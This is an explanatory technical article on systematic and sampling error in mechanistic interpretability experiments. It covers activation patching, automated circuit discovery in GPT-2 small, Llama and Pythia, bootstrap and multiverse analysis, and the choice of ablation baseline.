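# Systematic and statistical error in experiments on model internals, and multiverse sensitivity analysis

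## What an experiment on a model's internals measures

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Training produces those computations as a very large set of unlabelled numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's mechanisms as knowing them well enough to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which a researcher replaces or removes part of the network's computation while it runs, then measures how much the output changes.

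The resulting number is uncertain for two reasons. First, it comes from a finite sample of prompts, which introduces a sampling error that shrinks as the researcher adds more. Second, it depends on the researcher's choices of what to substitute for the missing part, which layer to test, what kind of sentence to use, and how to score the result. Adding more prompts doesn't reduce this second uncertainty. Multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, addresses it by running the experiment under every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results.

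### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Activations are the intermediate numbers the transformer computes between the text and the logits. They depend on the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

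At each token position the model carries a list of numbers called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its place in the sentence, then passes through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. These components take the stream as input and add their outputs to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, so at any depth it equals the starting encoding plus the sum of all earlier outputs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out. Much of what follows relies on that sum, because a researcher can swap one term and leave the rest alone.

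An attention head moves information between positions. It gives a weight to the current position and each earlier one, then brings a weighted mix of their information into the current position. An MLP block works on each position separately, passing the stream through a bank of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers have studied its circuits more than any other model's.

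### The running example

The best-studied behaviour in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model sentences such as this one, which should end in "Mary":

> When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

This is a clean prompt, one that elicits the behaviour. A corrupted prompt matches it closely but changes or removes the right answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, swap the second "John" for a third name:

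> When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to

Now neither name occurs twice, and "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.

The usual score for the task is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. If "Mary" has a logit of 16.0 and "John" has 12.5, the logit difference is 3.5, which makes "Mary" about 33 times as probable as "John" (e to the power 3.5). Raising both logits equally, for instance by making all names more likely, leaves the score unchanged. Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

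### Activation patching

To find out which components produce that preference, researchers mostly use activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from a run on a different prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
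2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the saved clean value. Later layers then compute as normal from the altered stream.

If the patched run restores "Mary", the component carried information that matters for the answer. Repeating the third step for every head shows which heads carry that information.

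This version, called denoising, restores a behaviour. The opposite version, noising, breaks one: the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts an activation from the corrupted run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a small invented circuit to show that the two methods can find different components. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B both work. Breaking either one ruins the answer, so noising finds both. Restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising misses both. If C needs only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising misses them.

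In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads that copy the correct name to the output only when the researcher disables the heads that normally do so. An experiment that disables the normal heads therefore understates how much they contribute.

Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The "Mary and John" sentence and its "Sally" version share the same grammar, setting and two candidate names. A component that only makes a name likely after "gave a drink to" does the same thing in both runs, so swapping its activation changes little.

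To compare results across prompts and models, researchers usually rescale the logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use the percentage of logit difference recovered:

$$\frac{\text{logit difference of the altered model}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100$$

If the full model scores 3.5 and the altered one 2.8, the altered model recovers 80%. The figure can exceed 100%, and it falls below zero when the altered model prefers the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda instead set the corrupted run to 0 and the clean run to 1, and report where the patched run falls between them. With the "Sally" corruption, the two scales give nearly the same result because the corrupted run scores about zero. They differ if the corrupted sentence reads "Mary gave a drink to", which makes "John" the right answer. If the clean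 run then scores 3.5 and the corrupted run −3.5, an altered run that scores 0 has recovered 0% on the first scale and 50% on the second.

### Circuits and automated discovery

Patching one component at a time gives a list of components that matter. The larger aim is to find a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads, with three main groups. The first group responds to the repetition of "John", the second uses that signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John", and the third copies the remaining name to the output.

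The standard check on such a claim is to measure faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that no longer carries its normal information about the input, such as zero, an average, or an activation from another prompt. Patching in a corrupted activation is therefore one form of ablation. According to Miller and colleagues, the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference in its original test.

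Many circuits include edges as well as components. An edge is a connection through which one component reads the output of an earlier one. Since a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, a researcher can test an edge by replacing one output in that sum for one component and leaving the original in place for all the others. A head in the last layer of GPT-2 small reads each of 144 earlier outputs, counting the initial encoding, through three separate inputs (its query, key and value), so it has 432 edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 edges in the whole model.

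Researchers found the first circuits by hand, patching backwards from the output. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works back from the output towards the input, cutting one edge at a time and leaving it out if the cut shifts the model's predictions by less than a preset threshold. On the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified.

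A simpler method scores each edge by how much the metric changes when the researcher patches that edge alone, then keeps the top few hundred. The ranking usually ignores the sign of the change, because some edges make the right answer less likely but still belong to the mechanism.

Exact scoring takes one patched run per edge, which is slow even for GPT-2 small, so most automated methods estimate the scores from gradients. A gradient is the slope of the metric as an activation changes. Edge attribution patching multiplies that slope by the gap between the clean and corrupted activations, which gives the effect the patch would have if the metric changed linearly with the activation. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) show in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the scores of all edges. The linear assumption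 is only roughly true, and in a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with exact patching (R² of 0.27). Even so, the method matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Hanna and colleagues improved it by averaging the slope over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one, which helps when the slope at the clean input is near zero. That variant did best on average when Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared discovery methods in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Exact patching did not always do best in that comparison, possibly because it ran on fewer examples, or because scoring edges one at a time misses their combined effects.

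Two searches on the same model can return different circuits. Researchers usually compare them by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If one circuit has 100 edges, another has 150, and they share 50, then they contain 200 distinct edges in total and the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. Two circuits of 100 edges that share half their edges score 0.33, not 0.5. Jaccard overlap compares only which edges the circuits contain, and Hanna and colleagues found that a circuit can overlap heavily with a reference circuit without being faithful to the model.

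### Seven studies, seven procedures

Anyone running one of these experiments has to settle at least the following:

- which parts of the model to treat as units (layers, heads, MLP blocks, neurons)
- whether to replace a component's whole output, a single edge, or a path through several edges
- what value to put in place of the original activation
- whether to intervene at every token position or only at chosen ones
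- whether to break the behaviour or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it
- which metric to use
- which sentence templates to use, and how to corrupt them
- for automated discovery, how to score edges and how many to keep

Early researchers chose procedures to suit the behaviour they were studying. In 2020 Vig and colleagues patched heads and neurons to study gender bias. In 2022 Meng and colleagues traced factual recall through whole layers, and the IOI circuit was published the same year. ACDC followed in 2023, as did three more hand-built analyses: Heimersheim and Janiak on Python docstrings; Hanna, Liu and Variengien on Greater-Than; and Nanda and colleagues on which sport a named athlete plays. Each study reported its result under its own procedure, and readers could not tell how much of the result came from the procedure.

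In 2023, Zhang and Nanda saw little agreement on method and warned that published findings might be highly sensitive to these settings. A year later, Miller and colleagues compared the seven studies on the first six choices in the list and found that no two studies matched on all six. Two pairs differed on only one choice: the ACDC and Greater-Than studies on whether to replace edges or paths, and the Greater-Than and sports studies on whether to intervene at every token position. The comparison leaves out the metric, which also varied. ACDC used a distance between whole output distributions, and the Greater-Than study used a difference in probabilities.

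| Study | Parts of the model | Unit of intervention | Replacement value | Token positions | Direction | Where the intervention falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Component | Clean activation | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Component | Clean activation | Chosen | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Path to find the circuit, component to test it | Mean activation | Chosen | Break | Outside the circuit |
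| ACDC | Heads, MLP blocks | Edge | Corrupted activation | All | Break | Outside the circuit |
| Docstring | Heads | Component | Clean activation | Chosen to find the circuit, all to test it | Restore | Circuit |
| Greater-Than | Heads, MLP blocks | Path | Corrupted activation | All | Break | Outside the circuit |
| Sports players | Heads, MLP blocks | Path | Corrupted activation | Chosen | Break | Outside the circuit |

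## Sampling error and systematic error

A measurement can miss the true value because of systematic error or random error. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) defines a systematic error as a consistent deviation in one direction, such as one caused by a miscalibrated instrument. A random error is an irregular fluctuation from one measurement to the next. Averaging repeated measurements reduces the random error but not the systematic error. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) makes the same distinction for physics, noting that systematic uncertainty persists even with infinite data unless someone corrects the assumption behind it.

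In a patching experiment, random error comes from the choice of prompts. A network gives the same output each time it runs on the same prompt, apart from rounding differences, so repeating the experiment unchanged adds no information. Sampling error is the difference between the average effect on the prompts tested and the average over the whole population of such prompts, with the procedure held fixed. Systematic error is a shift that the procedure itself produces. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are one source of it, because they hide part of the normal heads' contribution, and using 10,000 prompts instead of 100 does not reduce this effect.

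### One equation for both errors

Call one complete combination of choices (ablation baseline, layer, metric, prompts and every other setting) a specification, *s*. The effect that a researcher measures on prompt *i* is then

$$y_{s,i} = \tau + b_s + \varepsilon_{s,i}$$

The target τ is the average effect the researcher wants to know. The shift $b_s$ is the same for every prompt. The noise $\varepsilon_{s,i}$ comes from the particular prompt, averages zero over the population, and has standard deviation σ. The equation assumes that all specifications estimate the same target, which is not always true.

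Averaging over *n* prompts leaves τ and $b_s$ alone and shrinks only the noise. The expected squared error of the average is

$$E\left[(\bar{y}_s - \tau)^2\right] = b_s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

This follows from squaring the error, which is $b_s$ plus the average noise. The result is $b_s^2$ plus the square of the average noise plus a cross term. The cross term has an expected value of zero because the noise does, and the expected square of the average noise is its variance, which is σ²/*n* for *n* independent draws. Prompts built from the same template are not quite independent, so the true sampling error is often larger than this formula gives.

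The square root of the second term, σ/√*n*, is the standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured average. Over repeated samples, 95% of such intervals contain the specification's estimand, τ + $b_s$, which is the quantity it would measure with unlimited data. They contain τ 95% of the time only if the shift $b_s$ is zero.

Suppose the target is 0.9, the shift is 0.3 and the per-prompt standard deviation is 1.0. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.2 and the interval contains 0.9 in about 68% of samples. With 100 prompts, it contains 0.9 in 15% of samples, and with 400 it almost never does, because it has narrowed around 1.2. The larger experiment therefore has a smaller standard error but a more misleading interval for the target.

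### The crossover

Suppose the per-prompt standard deviation is still 1.0, and the shifts of the defensible specifications scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The sampling variance is then 1/*n*, and the variance between specifications is 0.3², or 0.09. The two are equal when *n* = 1/0.09, or about 11 prompts. With more prompts than that, the choice of specification matters more than the sample.

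| Prompts | Standard error from sampling | Spread between specifications | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.300 | 0.436 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.316 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.300 | 0.304 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the total error by about 5%. These numbers are invented, and the crossover is sensitive to them because it equals the per-prompt variance divided by the variance between specifications. If the specifications scattered by only 0.03, the crossover would be at about 1,100 prompts, and sampling error would dominate in an experiment with a few hundred.

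The calculation also assumes that the shifts average to zero across specifications. If every defensible specification is biased in the same direction, comparing them will not reveal the bias.

### What a p-value tests

Suppose a researcher ablates one head on 400 prompts, using two ablation baselines. The logit difference falls by an average of 1.2 with one baseline and 0.6 with the other. Each standard error is 0.05, so the results are 24 and 12 standard errors from zero, and both are significant by any convention. Yet one effect is twice the other, and their confidence intervals (1.10 to 1.30 and 0.50 to 0.70) do not overlap.

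Each p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average effect *under that same specification* were zero. Both tests correctly rule out a zero effect. Neither test measures how much the specification itself shifts the estimate, or indicates whether a third baseline would give 0.9 or 0.1.

The null hypothesis of zero effect is also easy to reject here, because ablating almost any component changes the logits a little. With 400 prompts, an average effect of 0.1 is significant at the usual 5% level, even though it is under 3% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI.

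### Paired comparisons

To compare two specifications, a researcher normally runs both on the same prompts. The results are then correlated, because a prompt on which the head matters a lot under one baseline tends to be one on which it matters a lot under the other. The right analysis subtracts one result from the other prompt by prompt and works with the differences. Their variance is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

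where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of results. If both standard deviations are 1.0 and ρ is 0.9, the variance of the differences is 0.2, and with 400 prompts the standard error of the average difference is 0.022. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives 0.071. A real gap of 0.06 between the baselines is 2.7 standard errors on the paired analysis and less than one on the other, so a researcher who only checks whether the two confidence intervals overlap would miss it.

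A drawback of sharing prompts is that ten specifications run on the same 400 prompts do not provide 4,000 independent observations. If those prompts happen to be unusual, all ten results shift together, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

Pairing also helps in the rare cases where the target is known and systematic error can be observed directly. Attribution patching is one such case, because exact patching gives the value it is meant to estimate. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, subtract the estimate from the exact effect for the same component on the same prompt. Random gaps would cancel over many prompts, but these mostly didn't in the attention heads of two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, completing factual statements. The researchers averaged each measured head's gap over a separate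 set of calibration prompts and added that average to the head's estimate. This cut the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. A correction fixed in advance can only remove error that recurs from one set of prompts to the next, so most of this error was systematic.

Averaging the exact effects from the calibration prompts and ignoring the estimates is simpler, but it left 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as the correction did. This is probably because the correction pairs the exact and estimated effects on each prompt. A head's effect varies a good deal between prompts, so a handful of prompts gives a poor average, but the gap between the exact and estimated effects on the same prompt appears to vary much less.

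The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on IOI with the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues had made their exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates, so the gaps they recorded for a head were a biased sample of its gaps, and correcting with them introduced a new systematic error.

### The bootstrap

The formula σ/√*n* works for averages. For a median, a ratio or the overlap between two circuits there is often no convenient formula, and researchers use the bootstrap instead. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population:

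1. From the *n* prompts, draw *n* at random with replacement. Some prompts appear two or three times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Run the whole analysis on the resampled prompts and record the result.
3. Repeat, typically a thousand times or more for a cheap statistic.
4. Use the standard deviation of the recorded results as the standard error, or take the range that holds the middle 95% of them as a confidence interval.

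To compare specifications, the researcher resamples prompts and keeps all of a prompt's results together, which preserves the pairing. To test a circuit, the researcher runs the discovery algorithm on each resampled dataset and measures how much the resulting circuits overlap.

The bootstrap estimates only sampling error. Every resample goes through the same procedure and has the same bias, so a badly biased specification can still have a narrow bootstrap interval.

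### A variance analysis of circuit discovery

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Peyrard and Portet, 2025), published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most thorough application of these ideas to circuits. It treats a discovery algorithm as a statistical estimator and examines how much the algorithm's output varies when something in the set-up changes.

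They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained further to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model reads "The worker" or "The workers" and must supply a matching verb. To find circuits, they used edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, mainly EAP-IG, Hanna and colleagues' version that averages slopes. Besides overlap, they measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

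Méloux and colleagues began with the effect of a single edge on a single prompt. In GPT-2 small, on both Greater-Than and IOI, they ablated edges exactly and computed each edge's coefficient of variation across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean). Even these exact effects varied widely. EAP's estimates had smaller means and standard deviations than the exact effects but consistently higher coefficients of variation, so the approximation adds relative noise of its own. The conference abstract of *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* concludes that a component's causal effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property.

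That conclusion is fair for a single prompt, but it has two limitations. The coefficient of variation becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, as it will be for many edges, since discovery methods discard most of them as unimportant. Averaging over more prompts also reduces the error in the mean. An edge with a coefficient of 3 has a standard error of 30% of its mean after 100 prompts and about 9% after 1,000.

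Noise in the scores has a larger effect at the next step, when the algorithm keeps the top-ranked edges and drops the rest. Suppose the lowest-ranked edge it keeps scores 0.050, the highest-ranked edge it drops scores 0.048, and each score has an independent standard error of 0.010. A fresh sample would reverse their order about 44% of the time, so small changes in the scores can change which edges are kept. Requiring a connected path makes this worse, because losing one linking edge can disconnect all the edges connected through it.

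Méloux and colleagues then varied the data by bootstrap resampling, generating fresh datasets from the same source, and paraphrasing the prompts. In their main comparison, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 under paraphrasing. They interpret this as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the sample. Taken at face value, it would also mean that drawing different prompts from one dataset changes a circuit more than rewording all of them.

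However, the average for paraphrasing covers five combinations of model and task, while the other two averages each cover eight. Paraphrasing was not an option for subject-verb agreement, whose prompts come from a grammar.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | Fresh datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
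| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Average of the five shared rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The gap between bootstrap and paraphrase widens when only the five shared rows are compared, to 0.43 against 0.80. The mismatch in coverage therefore doesn't explain the gap, and had made it look smaller.

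The first two columns are harder to reconcile. A bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh samples, so if both started from equally large datasets of the same kind, they should give similar overlaps, but on the shared rows they give 0.43 and 0.75. Part of the reason may lie in the IOI data, where the base Llama model's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap but on only 15% with fresh datasets and 16% with paraphrases. The study used both an existing IOI dataset and a prompt generator, and the bootstrap may have resampled the existing dataset while the other two conditions relied on the generator. That can't be the whole explanation, because on Greater-Than the base Llama model's errors are nearly equal in all three conditions and the overlaps still differ. Whatever the cause, the table is weak evidence that sampling matters more than wording.

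**Settings.** Next, Méloux and colleagues held the dataset fixed and changed the scoring method, the way the algorithm aggregates scores, or the value that replaces the original activation. The table gives the size of each circuit in the instruction-tuned Llama model and its overlap with the most central of the seven circuits.

| Scoring method | Aggregation | Replacement value | Greater-Than | IOI | Agreement |
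|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 23 edges, 0.42 | 3 edges, 0.29 | 18 edges, 0.54 |
| EAP-IG on activations | Sum | Corrupted | 17 edges, 0.10 | 12 edges, 0.13 | 24 edges, 0.53 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Median | Corrupted | 10 edges, 0.09 | 6 edges, 1.00 | 21 edges, 0.84 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Sum | Mean | 28 edges, 1.00 | 7 edges, 0.18 | 24 edges, 0.96 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | Sum | Mean at each position | 33 edges, 0.30 | 6 edges, 1.00 | 22 edges, 0.81 |
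| EAP-IG on inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 16 edges, 0.57 | 7 edges, 0.18 | 25 edges, 1.00 |
| Slopes at the two endpoints only | Sum | Corrupted | 16 edges, 0.42 | 9 edges, 0.07 | 16 edges, 0.58 |

All seven searches used the same prompts, so the disagreement comes from the settings, not from sampling. Even a seemingly minor change, from a sum to a median, leaves a Greater-Than circuit of 10 edges, only 3 of which are also in the central circuit.

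But how much do these circuits explain in the first place? On IOI, all seven disagree with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and on subject-verb agreement on at least 73%. Instability among circuits that fail to reproduce the behaviour reveals little about the mechanism behind it. Greater-Than is the better test. There, six of the seven circuits disagree with the model on about 20% of prompts, almost regardless of which edges they contain. The settings changed the list of edges a great deal and this measure of behaviour hardly at all. (The exception is the circuit that used position-by-position means, at 41%.)

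A larger experiment on GPT-2 small varied several settings at once and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's edges, or 1.4%, appeared in any of them. Of those, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and only four in the published ranking appeared in more than 80%.

Méloux and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small by replacing the usual intervention with noise added to the token embeddings, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. Stronger noise generally produced circuits that were less faithful and overlapped less. Above an amplitude of 0.5, the circuits became more alike again but performed poorly. In terms of the equation, the variance had fallen while the shift had grown, so a researcher who looked only at stability would have preferred those circuits. They recommend an amplitude of about 0.2 as a stress test, because relative variation peaks there while circuit error is still fairly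 low.

### Small circuits and the 0.8 threshold

Méloux and colleagues urge researchers to report bootstrap overlap routinely and propose a threshold of 0.8. Only one of the eight bootstrap results meets it, GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, which scores 1.00. That circuit usually consists of a single edge, so the perfect score means that the search found the same edge every time, which is much easier than recovering the same 20 edges.

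When circuits are this small, a single edge can change their Jaccard overlap a lot. If two circuits each have *k* edges and differ in one, the overlap is (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1), which is 0 for one edge, 0.71 for six and 0.98 for a hundred. Two equally large circuits with fewer than nine edges must be identical to reach 0.8, while two hundred-edge circuits can differ in 11 edges and still pass. The lowest figure in the table of settings, 0.07, comes from a nine-edge circuit that shares one edge with a six-edge one. A second shared edge would have raised it to 0.15.

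The circuits found for IOI in the base Llama model were similarly unstable under bootstrap resampling, with a mean pairwise overlap of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33. Some pairs were nearly identical and others had almost nothing in common, so the mean describes neither group well. A fixed threshold would be more useful if reported with the circuit's size and error.

Two random sets of 20 edges in GPT-2 small would share at least one edge only about once in 80 tries. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore strong evidence that two searches are responding to something in common, even though it fails the proposed threshold by a wide margin.

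### When sampling error is the larger problem

Going by the crossover calculation, sampling error may no longer be a problem for an average effect once an experiment has a few hundred prompts. It is often still a problem for the list of edges in a circuit, where it can be larger than the difference a researcher set out to study.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models use different circuits for rare and common words. They used a copying task in which a string of random words repeats its opening, and the model must supply the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control condition that followed natural frequencies, and ran ACDC three times per condition with newly drawn words. Across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

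In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.366, but circuits from two draws of the same band overlapped by only 0.385. The low overlap between bands is therefore not strong evidence for specialised circuits. Across all five models, same-band overlap ranged from 0.385 to 0.795, and changing the band lowered it by 0.013 to 0.032. The bootstrap intervals for these gaps exclude zero, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects. But the effect is about the size of the ordinary scatter between draws, and a study with one circuit per band could not have distinguished it from that scatter.

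The same is true of individual edges. Only 1% to 2% of the edges that appeared in a single condition were stable across draws, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to all five conditions, so most of what looked specific to a band was noise from the extraction.

Some of this noise comes from the algorithm and would occur with any prompts. ACDC has to visit the heads within a layer in some order, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order, with the same threshold, produces substantially different circuits. The choice of order is arbitrary, like that of a random seed, so researchers can run several orders and report the spread.

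A better scoring rule can also reduce the noise. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average slope along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Suppose the path has two steps, with a slope of 2 in the first, where the activation doesn't move, and 0 in the second, where it moves by 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, although the metric doesn't respond to the activation in the step where it moves. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each step's slope by the change within that step, which here gives 0. They compared circuits from four separate subsets of 1,000 prompts per task, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. Circuits found with their score overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, at comparable faithfulness. The score did not remove the differences between sentence templates, which behave like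 a property of the model rather than noise.

Repeating the extraction is the more general remedy. When Makou and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in most draws, the circuits' accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. They estimate from a power analysis that detecting gaps as small as theirs requires two to five draws per band.

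## The value that replaces an ablated activation

Repeating an extraction averages out noise from the prompts, but it doesn't remove a shift caused by the ablation baseline, the value that replaces the original activation. The researcher has to choose a baseline whenever they remove a component, because a transformer layer can't run with part of its input missing. Later layers then process the baseline like any other value.

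### Six baselines

Let $A(x)$ be a component's activation on prompt $x$, $M(x)$ the model's output, and $M_A(x, a)$ its output on $x$ when the researcher replaces $A(x)$ with $a$. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the common baselines as different choices of $a$. In the table, $X$ and $X'$ are prompts drawn independently from the population, $Z$ is random noise, $\pi(x)$ is a prompt matched to $x$, and $L$ is a loss that measures how far the ablated output is from the original.

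| Baseline | Replacement $a$ | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including any constant part of the activation | Nothing |
| Mean | $E[A(X')]$ | Whatever varies between prompts | The average activation |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | This prompt's information | Whatever all prompts share, plus details of an unrelated prompt |
| Gaussian noise | $A(x) + Z$ | Fine detail, and more of it as the noise grows | A blurred copy of the original |
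| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | Whatever differs between the prompt and its match | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Optimal | $\arg\min_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]$ | Whatever varies between prompts | A constant chosen to do the least damage |

Zero ablation is the simplest, but zero has no special meaning in most models. If a head adds roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, later layers have adapted to that vector, and zero ablation removes it along with the rest of the head's output. Mean and resample ablation leave it in place. In a small compiled model whose algorithm is known, Miller and colleagues found that this difference alone changes which edges belong to the correct circuit. Zero is a natural "no information" value if training includes dropout, which sets random activations to zero. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages a model to spread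 the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to say what any one of them does.

Mean ablation can leak information about the prompt. Researchers usually compute a separate mean for each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the mean at that position is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

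Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the input embeddings of a few key tokens, such as the name of a landmark. Downstream components then compute their activations from the noisy embeddings.

Counterfactual ablation patches in activations from a corrupted prompt, as in the earlier example with the "Sally" sentence. The corrupted prompt needs nearly the same tokens in the same positions as the original, and someone has to design it for each behaviour. For some behaviours there isn't a good match. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" gives "Paris is not a city in the country of", which moves every later token along by one, so the replacement at "city" comes from "a". Many papers, including Miller and colleagues', call this baseline resample ablation, but here that term means taking the replacement from an independently drawn prompt.

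Li and Janson call a method total ablation if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt, as it is in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Gaussian noise and counterfactual ablation are partial because their replacement values still depend on the prompt.

### Deleting information and inserting it

When a researcher replaces an activation, the output can get worse for two reasons. The model loses information it was using, which Li and Janson call deletion. The replacement can also carry false information, which they call spoofing. This false information might make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or it might conflict with information from other components, so that later layers receive a combination that never came up in training.

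Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, and one component that distinguishes them. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss is the KL divergence from the original output, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and here it would be log 2, or about 0.69. If the researcher instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, so all of the extra loss comes from spoofing.

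A more familiar worry is that ablation takes the model "out of distribution", into internal states it never reaches on real text, but Li and Janson consider that description too blunt. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the others in its layer, so nearly any intervention on a single component creates a combination of values that would not occur naturally. Many such combinations do no harm, because later layers treat the new value just like the old one. In the two-input classifier, by contrast, the inserted activation does the most damage possible even though the component really produces it.

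If a component's importance is defined by how well the model could do without its information, a researcher wants to measure the effect of deleting that information with as little spoofing as possible. Optimal ablation does this by searching for the replacement constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to the original.

### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest gap

The loss gap of an ablation method is the expected loss of the ablated model, measured against the full model's own outputs. For a constant replacement $a$, call it

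$$g(a) = E\left[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))\right]$$

Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ that minimises $g$, so its gap is $g(a^*)$. Now take any other total ablation method, which draws its replacement $A'$ independently of the prompt. Whenever the draw comes out as $a$, the prompts still follow their usual distribution, so the expected loss is $g(a)$. Averaging over the draws gives

$$\Delta = E[g(A')] \geq g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

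because an average of values of $g$ can't be smaller than its minimum. Zero and mean ablation are the cases in which the draw always comes out the same. The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation or Gaussian noise. Their replacements depend on the prompt, so they can pass on useful information and in principle reach a smaller gap.

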